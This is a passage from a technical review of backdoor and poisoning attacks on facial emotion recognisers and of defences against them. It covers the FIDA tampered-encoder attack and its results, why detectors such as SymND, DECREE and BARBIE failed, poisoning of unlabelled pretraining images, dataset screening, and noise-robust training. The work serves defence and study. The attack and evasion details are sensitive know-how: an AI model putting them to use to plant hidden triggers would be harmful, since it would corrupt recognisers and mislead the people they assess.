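and would choose that label over all others combined only if $n$ exceeds $c$. For an unusual pair of purple sunglasses, $c$ is close to zero, so a few dozen images may be enough. For an attacker who wants smiles to mean "neutral", $c$ could be most of the 4,772 happy faces in the RAF-DB training set. By the time the trigger worked, the model would also be calling most happy faces neutral. Happiness makes up 39% of the test set, so clean accuracy would collapse. The result would be a crude label-flipping attack that any test would reveal.

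A facial trigger can stay hidden in an emotion recogniser only if it is rare in the clean data or varies independently of emotion. Eyebrow thickness is a better candidate than eyebrow position, because raised brows are a normal part of surprise and fear.

The overlap also makes attacks harder to measure. If an editing app puts a smile on an angry face and the model predicts "happiness", the model may be right. An attack that uses smiles to trigger "happiness" could therefore appear to succeed 90% of the time without having changed the model. Running a clean model on the edited faces exposes part of this problem. People should also relabel the edited faces, and the test should include only those they still label with the original emotion.

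A developer also cannot easily remove such a trigger from the input. A company could ask drivers to take off unusual sunglasses, but blurring everyone's eyebrows would discard information that the recogniser needs.

### A tampered encoder and clean emotion labels

*FIDA* (Chen, Yin and colleagues, August 2026) reported a backdoor, the Feature Instability-Driven Attack, that worked on facial emotion labels. A limited search of research papers found no other backdoor study on RAF-DB, FER2013, AffectNet or micro-expressions. The attacker tampers only with the encoder that the victim downloads, and the victim then trains on unaltered images and labels.

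The encoder is trained by self-supervised learning, which uses unlabelled pictures. SimCLR, a common version, makes two altered copies of each picture by cropping, recolouring or blurring it, and trains the encoder to give both copies similar features. Chen and colleagues first trained a clean encoder this way on either WIKI_CROP, a set of portraits from Wikipedia and the film database IMDb, or FairFace, a set of faces balanced across seven racial groups.

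The attacker then continues training with a separate collection of faces and ten reference images that represent the target class. If $f$ is the clean encoder, $f'$ the tampered one, $T(x)$ the face $x$ with the trigger and $r$ a reference image, the attacker has two main aims:

$$f'(x) \approx f(x), \qquad f'(T(x)) \approx f'(r)$$

One training goal keeps the encoder useful for ordinary faces. Another gives every triggered face nearly the same features as the reference images. A third makes triggered faces harder for a detector to flag when it adds noise to them.

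The attacker doesn't need to know which classifier the victim will build because, as with feature collision, two faces with nearly identical features must get nearly identical scores. If the victim's classifier learns from clean data to label faces like the reference images with a certain emotion, it will give triggered faces the same label.

In the main experiments, the trigger was a pair of thickened eyebrows that software drew to fit each face. The victim froze the encoder and trained a small classifier on clean labelled images. Besides emotion classification, Chen and colleagues tested race and age classification on UTKFace.

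| Pretraining faces | Victim's task | Accuracy, clean encoder | Accuracy, tampered encoder | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WIKI_CROP | Emotion, RAF-DB | 66.23% | 66.72% | 99.10% |
| FairFace | Emotion, RAF-DB | 71.47% | 65.48% | 97.47% |
| WIKI_CROP | Race, UTKFace | 76.29% | 76.92% | 99.82% |
| FairFace | Race, UTKFace | 79.73% | 76.46% | 99.41% |
| WIKI_CROP | Age, UTKFace | 63.56% | 62.33% | 99.87% |
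| FairFace | Age, UTKFace | 65.73% | 65.12% | 99.29% |

With the WIKI_CROP encoder, the victim's accuracy on emotions rose slightly after the attack. The gain is about 15 of the 3,068 test images, so it is probably chance, but a developer would see no sign of damage. Chen and colleagues excluded target-class images from the attack success rate in two UTKFace experiments, but not in the emotion results. Including them makes little difference here. Even if the target was happiness, the largest class, and every failure occurred on another emotion, the success rate without target-class images would still be about 98.5%.

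Tampering with the FairFace encoder lowered accuracy on emotions by 6 points, or about 184 test images, which is hard to reconcile with Chen and colleagues' description of the loss as negligible. A version of the attack without the noise-related goal still lowered accuracy by 5.3 points, so most of the loss seems to come from the rest of the tampering. That version's trigger failed completely on RAF-DB with this encoder, although it worked at least 97% of the time in the other five settings. Chen and colleagues do not explain the failure.

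A developer can notice a 6-point loss in accuracy only with a baseline for comparison. Someone who downloads the encoder and sees an accuracy of 65% may conclude that it isn't very good. Comparing it with a separately obtained copy, or with the accuracy the original publisher reported for the same test, could reveal the loss.

The victim in this experiment was a weak emotion recogniser. It used 64 by 64 pixel faces and a small encoder, and reached about 66% accuracy on RAF-DB, compared with 92% for the best recogniser that Jamróz and colleagues tested. Retraining the whole encoder defeated single-image feature collision and might also weaken this backdoor, but Chen and colleagues did not test this.

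The other tests used race labels on UTKFace. The attack succeeded 99% of the time with reddened lips, 96% with drawn glasses and 82% with drawn beards. Success also fell to 88% with BYOL and 80% with MoCo v2, two self-supervised methods tested in place of SimCLR. Strong blur and JPEG compression reduced success substantially, while random pixel noise mostly lowered accuracy on images without a trigger. The attack remains untested with real makeup or accessories worn in front of a camera.

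Thick eyebrows, red lips, glasses and beards are also common, so some users may look enough like the trigger to activate the backdoor by accident. The rate of accidental activation may differ with age, gender, skin tone and culture. Chen and colleagues raised this concern but did not measure how often accidental activation happens. They found that deliberate activation worked between 99.1% and 99.7% of the time across the four non-target racial groups.

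A related experiment on searching for similar faces shows why comparison with a clean model matters. With the tampered encoder, 93.5% of triggered searches returned someone from the target group among the top five results. The same searches did so 48.7% of the time with the clean encoder, so about half of the apparent success was not due to the tampering.

### Which detectors failed

Chen and colleagues tried several published defences against the tampered encoders. The table leaves out a variant of STRIP that gave the same result as the original.

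| Defence | What it looks for | Result |
|---|---|---|
| SymND | Features that stay unusually steady when noise is added to a face | Success on RAF-DB stayed at 99.10% |
| STRIP | Predictions that stay unusually steady when a face is blended with others | Clean and triggered faces had overlapping scores |
| ASSET | Training examples whose loss separates them from the rest | Found 0.08% of triggered faces |
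| DECREE | An unusually small trigger that could control the encoder | Scored the encoder 0.11, just above the 0.10 alarm limit |
| DeDe | Faces that a decoder reconstructs poorly from their features | Flagged 4,557 of 4,558 triggered faces, but also 4,538 of 4,741 clean ones |
| BARBIE | Models whose internal profile differs from that of clean models | Flagged every tampered encoder, but also 53% of clean profiles in the emotion test |

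SymND and BARBIE were the only detectors in the table with results on emotion labels. SymND was designed for self-supervised face encoders. When the attack was trained without the noise-related goal, SymND reduced its success from 97.84% to 1.30% on RAF-DB with the WIKI_CROP encoder. Its failure against the full attack therefore comes from that goal. An attacker who knows what a detector measures can train the encoder to look normal on that measurement.

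At its original setting, DeDe detected nearly all triggered faces but also rejected 96% of clean ones, which makes it useless at that setting. When false alarms were limited to 5%, it caught only 31% of triggered faces. BARBIE also often flags clean encoders if they were trained on a different collection of faces, because its definition of normal relies on clean encoders having similar training data. It might do better for a developer who has several trusted encoders trained on similar data.

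DECREE narrowly missed this encoder. Raising its alarm limit from 0.10 to 0.12 would have caught it, but Chen and colleagues do not report how many clean encoders would also fall below the new limit. Because the new limit would be chosen after seeing the attacker's score, catching this encoder would also be little evidence that DECREE could catch the next attack.

The repair method MIMIC was the most effective response on emotion labels. It uses the suspect encoder to train a replacement on a small set of trusted images, and the developer then trains a new emotion classifier. With WIKI_CROP, the backdoor's success rate on RAF-DB fell from 99.10% to 2.71%, which may be no higher than a clean model's ordinary error rate. Accuracy fell to 55.11%, 11 points lower than with the clean encoder. With FairFace, the success rate fell to 3.67% and accuracy to 59.65%. On race labels, the backdoor still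 succeeded about 45% of the time after the repair, so the emotion result may depend on the target or task.

The researchers who designed the attack ran these tests, and no independent group appears to have repeated them yet. The tests are strong evidence that an encoder can pass one detector and still be compromised, but they do not show that combining detectors would fail. Chen and colleagues suggest checking whether features change abruptly between neighbouring video frames, or whether the predicted emotion repeatedly differs from the emotion in the person's voice, but they tested neither idea.

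### Poisoned pictures without labels

An attacker can also plant a backdoor in an encoder without editing its weights directly, by poisoning the unlabelled images that someone else uses to train it. Saha and co-authors, cited by Chen and colleagues, added visible patches to some unlabelled images, which caused errors in classifiers built on the resulting encoder. Zhang and co-authors later made the added pattern almost invisible and able to survive the cropping and recolouring used in self-supervised training.

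The encoder trains without emotion labels, but its training pictures still show emotions. Suppose a small patch appears only in pictures of smiling people. Training gives similar features to different crops of the same picture, so the features of a crop with the patch move closer to those of a crop with the smile. The encoder may then place any face with the patch near smiling faces. When a developer later trains a classifier on clean labels, it learns to label this region of feature space "happiness", and the patch works as a trigger.

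None of the studies discussed here tests this kind of poisoning on emotion labels. It is probably harder to carry out than FIDA, because the attacker controls only some of the pictures and can't guarantee that training will produce the intended link. But it requires much less access. Anyone whose photographs end up in a scraped collection could attempt it, whereas a FIDA attacker must be able to supply or replace the encoder.

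| | Poisoned emotion dataset | Poisoned unlabelled pictures | Tampered encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the attacker changes | Images, labels or both | Images | Model weights |
| Poisoning rate | Share of the labelled set or of one class | Share of the pretraining pictures | Does not apply |
| Can relabelling the emotion images reveal it? | Yes, if labels are false | No | No |
| Most useful record | Annotator and source of each image | Source and hash of each pretraining picture | Publisher, version and hash of the encoder |

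A matching hash proves only that the encoder is the file its publisher released. Pretraining a new encoder in-house removes the need to trust that publisher, but if the training images come from the web, anyone who can post a photograph has a little influence over the encoder.

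## Screening a facial emotion dataset

Screening, or data sanitation, means finding suspect training examples and then removing, correcting or down-weighting them. It examines images and labels, so it cannot reveal a tampered encoder, although several checks depend on an encoder. The table lists seven checks in the order they are run. The first three need records and people, and the last four need a trained network.

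| Check | Can catch | Usually misses |
|---|---|---|
| Source records | Many suspect examples from one account, website or annotator | An attacker who uses many accounts |
| Duplicate search | One picture with two labels, or an altered copy of a known picture | A false label on a picture that appears once |
| Repeated labelling | Label flipping and backdoors with false labels | Clean-label poisoning, flips on ambiguous faces |
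| Nearest-neighbour labels | Scattered flips, feature collision | Flips where fear and surprise have similar features |
| Confident learning | Flips from one emotion to another | Clean-label poisoning, flips aimed at particular faces |
| Activation clustering | Backdoors with an obvious trigger and false labels | Faint triggers, clean-label poisoning |
| Spectral signatures | Backdoors with an obvious trigger and false labels | Clean-label backdoors |

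None of the studies discussed here runs these seven checks on a poisoned facial emotion dataset. The results below come from other kinds of data, and the figures for RAF-DB are calculations.

### Records, duplicates and second opinions

A developer who has source records can count the labels from each account, website and annotator and look for unusual totals. Suppose a dataset has RAF-DB's class shares and each annotator labels 2,000 images picked at random. Each should find about 46 fearful faces, and chance would rarely move that count by more than 13. An annotator who reports only 23 is worth checking, although honest annotators also draw the line between fear and surprise in different places. Comparing annotators on the same images is a better way to tell deliberate false labeling from honest disagreement. Counting labels by source would not reveal an attack in which 112 accounts each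 submit one false label.

A duplicate search compares perceptual hashes or encoder features for every pair of images, about 75 million pairs in the RAF-DB training set. A reviewer checks copies that have different labels. If the search finds an altered copy and its original, subtracting one from the other shows what changed, such as drawn-on glasses or a faint pixel pattern. Removing copies early also makes later checks more reliable, because several copies of one mislabelled face would make the wrong label look correct.

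Repeated labelling asks new annotators to label each face without seeing its current label. Suppose an attacker has relabelled fear faces as "surprise". If three new annotators each made the same error 15.3% of the time, as in AffectNet, a majority would choose the false label for only 6% of these faces, or about 7 of the 112 fear images that the RAF-DB attacker relabelled. But if the attacker had picked faces that 40% of people call surprised, a majority would choose the false label for 35% of them.

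After the attack, 1,402 images are labeled "surprise", so collecting three new votes on each would take 4,206 votes and cost about £840 at the rate Mertens and colleagues paid. A developer can save money by adding votes only where people disagree, or by sending those images to more experienced annotators. *Federated Learning, Mobile Emotion Recognition, and Client-Side Data Quality* describes both practices in crowdsourcing research.

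### Vision-language models as annotators

A vision-language model answers written questions about images, so it could provide cheap extra checks on labels. Vedernikov, Kumar and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Vision Large Language Models Are Good Noise Handlers in Engagement Analysis*, using videos of people taking online lessons, labelled with four levels of engagement instead of emotions. They used InternVL2 to answer 15 yes-or-no questions about gaze, facial expression, posture and distractions. They accepted a label if the model's answer matched it and rejected it otherwise.

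The model matched the human labels only 45% of the time, so this rule would reject more than half of them. Agreement fell to 29% when the model was asked for the engagement level in a single question, and a larger version reached only 30% even with the full questionnaire. A filter that rejects half of an unpoisoned dataset cannot identify a few poisoned examples. Vedernikov and colleagues kept the rejected videos, training on the accepted ones first and then adding the others with soft labels. This improved on the best earlier results by at most 1.21% on the main dataset. They avoided commercial models because they could not upload sensitive video, a restriction that many owners of face data share.

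Other projects use a model to select which labels people review. In *Dynamic Emotion and Personality Profiling for Multimodal Deception Detection* (2026), a model scored machine-made emotion labels for video and text and passed the low-scoring cases to five experts. The experts' agreement had a kappa of 0.85, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. However, they could see the language models' labels while they worked, which may have increased their agreement.

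*Fear Is Not Always Fear* (2026) audited emotion labels on text with better controls. The language model assessed 180 suspicious items and 60 ordinary ones without seeing the suspicion scores, and the resulting revision changed 62 training items. Including ordinary items matters for human reviewers too, because if they change ordinary labels as often as suspicious ones, the filter is no better than random selection at finding wrong labels. None of these projects tested deliberately poisoned data.

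### Comparing a face with its nearest neighbours

An encoder gives similar features to similar faces, so a label that differs from those of the closest faces is suspect. Dey and Islam (2026), in *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, write the disagreement for image $i$ as

$$d(i) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j \in \mathcal{N}_k(i)} \mathbf{1}[y_j \neq y_i]$$

where $\mathcal{N}_k(i)$ is the set of its $k$ nearest neighbours and $y$ is the label in the dataset. They use 20 neighbours and, as a practical rule, flag an image when more than half of them disagree.

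Suppose the encoder places fear faces only beside other fear faces. After the same 112 flips, an average of 60% of a flipped face's neighbours will have a different label from it, compared with 40% for a correctly labelled fear face. Because the mix of neighbours varies by chance, the check would catch about 76% of the flipped faces and wrongly flag about 13% of the correctly labelled ones. If the attacker flipped more than half the class, the check would mostly flag correct labels.

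Screening can also fail at 112 flips if the encoder mixes fear with surprise. Among faces equally typical of both classes, only 169 of every 1,571, or 11%, would still be labelled "fear". A fear face relabelled as surprise would then have a disagreement of 0.11 and pass, while a correctly labelled fear face would have 0.89 and be flagged.

Automatic correction would make things worse in that situation. *Label Sanitization against Label Flipping Poisoning Attacks* (Paudice, Muñoz-González and Lupu, 2018) proposed relabelling suspicious examples. According to Goldblum and colleagues, the method gives each example the most common label among its neighbours. Applied to the mixed faces, it would extend the attack by changing the remaining "fear" labels to "surprise".

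The check can also find feature collisions. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* lists a version designed to detect both these and the attack that surrounds its target with several poisoned samples.

### Confident learning

Confident learning uses a model's predictions on images it did not train on to estimate which labels are wrong. The procedure in *Confident Learning* (Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang, 2019) works with any classifier that outputs probabilities.

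1. Split the data into four parts. Train on three, predict the fourth, and repeat until every image has a prediction from a model that never saw its label.
2. For each emotion $j$, average the probability that the models gave to $j$ on the images labelled $j$. This average is the threshold $t_j$.
3. For each image labelled $i$, find the emotions whose probability reaches their own threshold, and take the most probable of them, $j$. If $j$ differs from $i$, count the image as a likely error.
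4. Scale the counts to the class sizes, remove the likely errors and retrain with adjusted class weights.

In symbols, with $X_j$ for the images labelled $j$ and $\hat p_j(x)$ for the predicted probability of $j$, the threshold and the table of counts are

$$t_j = \frac{1}{|X_j|}\sum_{x \in X_j}\hat p_j(x), \qquad C_{ij} = \Big|\Big\{x \in X_i : j = \arg\max_{l:\, \hat p_l(x) \ge t_l} \hat p_l(x)\Big\}\Big|$$

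Suppose the thresholds are 0.45 for fear and 0.80 for surprise. If an image labelled "surprise" has probabilities of 0.48 for fear and 0.50 for surprise, only fear reaches its threshold, so the method counts the image as fear mislabelled as surprise. Choosing the more probable emotion would have kept the surprise label. Separate thresholds help with rare emotions because recognisers seldom give them high probabilities.

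Northcutt and colleagues prove that the method finds every label error if the predictions are good enough and errors depend only on the true class. When labels are flipped in only one direction, the proof allows almost no prediction error. If the attacker picks fear faces at random, the held-out models give the flipped faces about the same fear probabilities as the fear faces still labelled "fear". The threshold is the average probability for those still labelled "fear", so only about half of the flipped faces would reach it, roughly 56 of 112. Accidental errors among the images labelled "fear" would lower the threshold, so more flipped faces would reach it.

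The other condition rarely holds for emotions, because annotators mislabel ambiguous faces more often than obvious ones. An attacker who targets one demographic group also violates it. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) found that even on the ordinary pictures in CIFAR-10, the images the method flagged did not match the ones people would pick.

### Activation clustering

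A poisoned model may classify both a frightened face in sunglasses and a genuine smile as "happiness", but for different reasons. In *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018) look for this difference in the network's last hidden layer. They train the network on the suspect data, record that layer's output for each image, group the outputs by class and compress them to fewer dimensions. They then use the k-means algorithm to divide each class into two clusters.

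It always produces two clusters, so the developer needs a way to tell whether one is poisoned. Chen, Carvalho and colleagues offer three. A cluster is suspect if it is smaller than the largest share of the class an attacker could plausibly have changed. For the 112 flips, that share is 8% of the images labelled "surprise". The silhouette score measures how well the clusters separate. For each image it equals

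$$\frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)}$$

where $a$ is the image's average distance to its own cluster and $b$ its average distance to the other. On handwritten digits, traffic signs and film reviews, an average above roughly 0.10 to 0.15 suggested poisoning. The slowest test retrains the network without the cluster and then classifies the removed images. If more of them receive one particular other label than their own, the cluster is probably poisoned.

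In those early experiments, k-means put poisoned and clean examples in different clusters more than 99% of the time. Later results were much worse. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) found that clean and backdoored sets had overlapping silhouette scores, with many clean sets scoring higher. In *BackdoorMBTI*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested the method on CIFAR-10 with a simple visible trigger and 10% of the training images poisoned. It found 45% of the poisoned images, but the reported scores imply that only about 9% of the images it flagged were poisoned, which is no better than picking images at random.

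Yu and colleagues also replaced a quarter of the labels with random wrong ones to imitate label noise. Detection accuracy rose from 54% to 64%, mostly because the method flagged fewer images, but the share of poisoned images it found fell to 34%.

Emotion classes also have natural subgroups. Surprised faces might split by whether the mouth is open, by sex or by camera angle, and a small subgroup of clean images could look just like a poisoned cluster.

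### Spectral signatures

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, look for the direction in which the features of one class vary most. If a group of poisoned images differs strongly from the rest, it will stretch the class along that direction. For each class, the developer computes the average feature vector $\bar f$, subtracts it from every image's features, and finds the direction $v$ of greatest variation by singular value decomposition. The outlier score of image $i$ is

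$$\tau_i = \big((f(x_i)-\bar f)\cdot v\big)^2$$

The developer then removes the highest-scoring images and retrains. Tran and colleagues remove 1.5 times the assumed maximum number of poisoned images from every class, because the developer does not know which class the attacker chose. On CIFAR-10, 250 poisoned images in one class were enough to create a backdoor. This step often removed all of them, and after retraining the trigger worked hardly more often than it did on a clean model.

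CIFAR-10 has 5,000 images per class, so the rule removes only a small share of them. On RAF-DB, the same rule with an assumed maximum of 112 would remove 168 images from each emotion. Only 169 images are still labeled "fear" after the attack, so one would remain. A developer using this method on emotion data has to set the limit as a share of each class.

The other obstacle is that clean and poisoned images may have features too similar to separate. The proof that the method works requires the squared distance between the two groups' average features to be at least $6\sigma^2/\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is the poisoned share of the class and $\sigma^2$ is an upper bound on each group's variance in any direction. With 112 of 1,402 images poisoned, the distance has to be about $8.7\sigma$. The method can still work at smaller distances, but fear and surprise faces have such similar features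 that it would probably miss plain label flips.

Clean-label backdoors evade screening for a similar reason. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) helped the defender by revealing which class was poisoned. The screening method could flag 135 of 800 images, 100 of which were poisoned, but in most tests it flagged none of the poisoned ones.

### Most flagged faces are honest

Suppose a check catches 80% of the 112 poisoned images in the RAF-DB training set and wrongly flags 10% of the 12,159 clean ones. It flags about 90 poisoned images and 1,216 clean ones, so only 7% of its flags are correct. For half its flags to be correct, it would have to wrongly flag no more than 0.74% of clean images.

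Checking only the images with a suspect label makes the flags more accurate, provided the suspicion is right. If the developer has reason to suspect false "surprise" labels, perhaps from a lopsided confusion matrix, the same check on the 1,402 images with that label flags about 90 poisoned images and 129 clean ones. The share of correct flags rises to 41%, and 219 images are few enough for people to review.

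Both calculations assume the check makes mistakes equally often on every emotion, which is unlikely. *Facial Expression Recognition in the Deep Learning Era* (2026), a review, notes that fear, disgust and contempt are hard to model because they are rare, and that labels vary with the annotator and cultural context. A detector flags labels that disagree with the labels of similar faces or with a model's prediction, and unpoisoned labels of these emotions often do. The rates below are invented, but they also average 10% over the whole set.

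| Label after the attack | Clean images | Wrongly flagged | Number flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Happiness | 4,772 | 3% | 143 |
| Neutral | 2,524 | 8% | 202 |
| Sadness | 1,982 | 10% | 198 |
| Surprise | 1,290 | 20% | 258 |
| Disgust | 717 | 30% | 215 |
| Anger | 705 | 20% | 141 |
| Fear | 169 | 35% | 59 |

With these rates, only 26% of the flags on images labelled "surprise" are correct, rather than 41%. No threshold can separate an attacker's false label from an honest disagreement about the same face, so the developer should trace flagged images back to the source records. Forty flags from one account are much stronger evidence of an attack than forty flags spread across forty accounts.

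### Choosing the encoder for screening

Activation clustering and spectral signatures usually take their features from a network trained on the suspect data. Training moves a mislabelled face's features towards those of the class on its label, which hides the error. Dey and Islam measured the effect with a backdoor planted by changing 3% of CIFAR-10's labels and none of its training images. The trigger later worked 99.7% of the time.

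The table compares the same nearest-neighbour check on features from different networks. Each value is the chance that a random poisoned image scores higher than a random clean one, in an attack that made dogs look like cats to the model. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Source of the features | Score |
|---|---|
| Network trained on the poisoned labels | 0.546 |
| DINOv2, a public encoder trained without labels | 0.967 |
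| Same network trained on clean labels | 0.995 |

The third network is only a comparison, since a developer with clean labels wouldn't need to screen them. The result suggests screening with an encoder that wasn't trained on the suspect labels. It doesn't show that DINOv2 would do as well on faces. Fearful and surprised faces differ less than dogs and cats do, and a general encoder may encode pose, hair or lighting more strongly than expression.

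An encoder trained on a different emotion dataset should separate expressions better, but it would also learn that dataset's labelling conventions. The developer can compare encoders by flipping some labels in a small trusted sample and counting how many of the flipped labels each encoder helps to find.

The encoder must also come from a trusted source. If a training set contained faces with FIDA's trigger and the attacker's label, the tampered encoder would place them among images with that label, and the nearest-neighbour check would pass them. Retraining a suspect encoder on trusted images may not fix it, as Goldblum and colleagues describe poisoning of pretraining data that persists after such retraining. It is safer to screen with a second encoder whose publisher has no connection to the data supplier.

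### Removing, relabelling or down-weighting

After screening, the developer can remove a flagged image, change its label or reduce its influence. All three fit into the training loss if each image has a weight $w_i$:

$$L = -\sum_i w_i \sum_k p_k^i \log q_k^i$$

Removal sets the weight to 0, down-weighting sets it between 0 and 1, and relabelling changes $p$. The table shows each response applied to the 219 flagged images from the narrowed search. The last column gives the ideal learner's boundary, which was 0.50 before the attack.

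| Response | False labels left | Clean images lost | Boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 112 | 0 | 0.83 |
| Give flagged images half weight | 112, of which 90 at half weight | 0 | 0.72 |
| Remove flagged images | 22 | 129 | 0.63 |
| Relabel all flagged images as fear | 151 | 0 | 0.49 |
| Have people review them and correct the false labels | 22 | 0 | 0.54 |

Removal doesn't restore the boundary because the 90 fear images are lost, leaving fear rarer than before. Relabelling everything only appears to repair the boundary, because new errors in one direction offset old ones in the other. The dataset then has more false labels than the attacker created, and a network that memorises them would classify about 10% of surprised faces as fearful.

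Human review gives the best result in the table, on the assumption that reviewers make no mistakes. Collecting three votes on each of the 219 images would cost about £130 at the earlier rate. The developer can change the label if the new votes clearly agree on another emotion, or use the votes as a soft label if they are split. Deleting an image makes more sense when its source is also suspect or the image has visibly been altered.

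Deletion does the most damage to rare emotions. With the uneven rates above, removing every flagged image from the whole dataset would leave 110 images labelled "fear", down from 281 before the attack. Northcutt and colleagues compensate for removed examples by giving the rest of the class more weight. If the method correctly estimated that 112 fear images had been mislabelled, each of the other 169 would get a weight of 281/169, or 1.66, which would restore the total influence of the class but not the variety of faces in it.

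Small demographic groups can lose even more. According to *Evaluating Test-Time Adaptation For Facial Expression Recognition Under Natural Cross-Dataset Distribution Shifts* (2026), about 8% of the people in RAF-DB are African-American. If the fear class has the same share, it contains about 22 such training images. A random attack on 40% of them would leave about 13 correctly labeled, and a filter that wrongly flags 35% of those would leave eight or nine. The filter may make more mistakes on this group because each face has fewer similar faces nearby to support its correct label. None of the studies discussed here measures that harm, so developers should count proposed deletions by emotion and group before approving them.

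Down-weighting keeps these faces in the training set. *Navigating Label Ambiguity for Facial Expression Recognition in the Wild* (2025) introduced NLA, a method that gives less weight to doubtful labels and adjusts the weights during training. *Faces or Models?* (2026) reports that NLA reached 89.93% accuracy on RAF-DB and beat competing methods at every level of added mislabelling, though those tests did not involve an attacker.

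Whatever the response, the developer has to retrain the model to find out whether it worked. In Dey and Islam's tests, confident learning ranked poisoned images better than a rival check in two of four attacks. In the dog-to-cat attack, however, the model retrained after confident learning kept 2.6 times as much of the attack's success. The rival compares each image with the average features of every class:

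$$p(i) = \max_c \langle f_i, \mu_c\rangle - \langle f_i, \mu_{y_i}\rangle$$

Here $f_i$ is the image's feature vector, $\mu_c$ is the average feature vector for class $c$, and a high score means that the image fits another class better than its labeled one. In the attack that disguised trucks as deer, deleting the highest-scoring 6% of the data removed the backdoor. SPECTRE, a more robust relative of spectral signatures, deleted 20% of every class and left a less accurate model. In the three attacks on more similar classes, about a quarter of the attack's success remained after the class-average check. Fear and surprise are more like those pairs than like trucks and deer. Deleting more images eventually stopped helping, even when the extra deletions caught more of the poison.

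### Attackers who know the filter

An attacker who knows how a developer screens data can choose poisoned examples that pass the screening. Goldblum and colleagues cite attacks that evade outlier detectors by placing poisoned examples close together, so that none looks isolated. Dey and Islam gave their attacker the defender's encoder and scoring code. The class-average check, which had done best against an ordinary attack, failed first. They consider this result a lower bound, because their attacker could choose which labels to change but not the new labels.

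A clean screening result therefore applies only to the checks, encoder and thresholds that produced it. Source records and independent votes are harder for an attacker to evade, because the attacker cannot compute in advance how new annotators will label a face. Screening should include both even when the automated checks find nothing.

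## Training methods that limit the harm

Screening rarely finds every poisoned image, so developers also need training methods that limit the damage from those that remain. Researchers have tested several methods for handling noisy labels on facial emotion data, but the label errors were random rather than chosen by an attacker. Published tests of the other defences below mostly used images of digits, clothing or everyday objects.

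### Faces with doubtful labels

A network usually learns the patterns that correctly labelled faces share before it memorises wrong labels. Mislabelled faces therefore tend to have high loss early in training, and many methods treat high loss as a sign of a wrong label.

*Suppressing Uncertainties for Large-Scale Facial Expression Recognition* (Wang, Peng and colleagues, 2020) presents the Self-Cure Network, a method designed for emotion data. It adds a small layer that gives each face an importance weight. Training ranks the faces by weight and relabels some of the lowest-ranked ones. But *Relative Uncertainty Learning for Facial Expression Recognition* (Zhang, Wang and Deng, 2021) reports that the network eventually memorises many wrong labels and then gives those faces large weights too.

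Their own method compares faces in pairs. It takes two faces with different labels and mixes their features $z_i$ and $z_j$:

$$\tilde z = a_i z_i + a_j z_j, \qquad a_i + a_j = 1$$

The classifier must then recognise both emotions from the mixture. An obvious grin remains recognisable even when it makes up a small share, so training gives the larger share to the harder face. A face's share therefore becomes a measure of uncertainty. When Zhang, Wang and Deng excluded the 30% of RAF-DB test faces with the highest uncertainty, accuracy rose from 89.0% to 97.4%. The same test using the Self-Cure Network's weights left accuracy at about 87%, so those weights did little to identify the faces that network misclassified.

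### Erasing Attention Consistency, step by step

*Learn From All* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) examines how a network memorises a wrong label. In one example, the network fitted the label "sadness" to a surprised face by relying on the frown and ignoring the open mouth, yet it still classified the mirror image of the face correctly. The paper's method, Erasing Attention Consistency (EAC), penalises this kind of memorising.

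1. Cover a random part of the face, choosing a new part each time the face comes up in training.
2. Make a mirror image of the partly covered face.
3. For both pictures, compute an attention map for each emotion, which shows how much each area contributes to that emotion's score.
4. Flip the mirror image's maps back and measure how much they differ from the maps of the unmirrored picture.
5. Compute the cross-entropy loss on the unmirrored picture only, add the difference between the maps, and adjust the network to reduce the total.

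If $F_c(h,w)$ is the value of feature $c$ at position $(h,w)$ and $W_{jc}$ is the classifier's weight linking that feature to emotion $j$, the attention map and the total loss are

$$M_j(h,w) = \sum_c W_{jc}\,F_c(h,w), \qquad L = L_{\text{cross-entropy}} + \lambda\, L_{\text{maps}}$$

If a network fits the false "sadness" label through the frown alone, its maps no longer match. When $\lambda$ is large (usually 5 in the main experiments), the total loss is lower if the network does not fit the wrong label.

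The table shows accuracy on the untampered RAF-DB test set after training with random wrong labels. ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 are standard networks, and MobileNet is a small one for phones. The two ResNet-18 figures without added noise come from *Navigating Label Ambiguity for Facial Expression Recognition in the Wild*.

| Wrong labels added | ResNet-18 | ResNet-18 with EAC | ResNet-50 | ResNet-50 with EAC | MobileNet | MobileNet with EAC |
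|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.42% | 89.05% | 88.75% | 90.35% | 83.31% | 86.47% |
| 10% | 81.01% | 88.02% | 83.44% | 88.62% | 77.80% | 82.63% |
| 20% | 77.98% | 86.05% | 79.11% | 87.35% | 70.60% | 81.65% |
| 30% | 75.50% | 84.42% | 71.67% | 85.27% | 62.48% | 79.82% |

At 30% noise, MobileNet loses 21 points without EAC and 7 with it. The results with noise are averages over the last five passes through the data, so they don't depend on stopping training at a lucky moment.

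All parts of the method are necessary. With ResNet-18 at 30% noise, leaving out the random covering reduced accuracy from 84.42% to 76.26%, barely better than ordinary training. This happened because the network gradually memorised the mirror images as well. Accuracy fell to 78.10% without the map comparison, and to 78.29% when the classification loss was computed on both pictures.

### What came after

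LA-Net, from 2023, adds information about facial landmarks. NLA, the weighting method from 2025, compares the model's probability for the given label with its highest probability for any other emotion. It multiplies each face's loss by $1 + w$, where $w$ is largest when the two probabilities are close, so ambiguous faces get the most weight. The multiplier never falls below 1, so a face with an implausible label loses influence only relative to the others. *Faces or Models?* summarises NLA as giving more weight to clearly labelled faces, which contradicts the paper that introduced the method.

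The table gives ResNet-18 results from the NLA paper. The last column shows recall for fear after training on RAF-DB's original labels.

| Method | 10% noise | 20% noise | 30% noise | Fear recall, no added noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 81.01% | 77.98% | 75.50% | 59.46% |
| Self-Cure Network, 2020 | 82.18% | 80.10% | 77.46% | – |
| Relative Uncertainty Learning, 2021 | 86.17% | 84.32% | 82.06% | 64.86% |
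| EAC, 2022 | 88.02% | 86.05% | 84.42% | 60.81% |
| LA-Net, 2023 | 88.75% | 87.12% | 85.33% | – |
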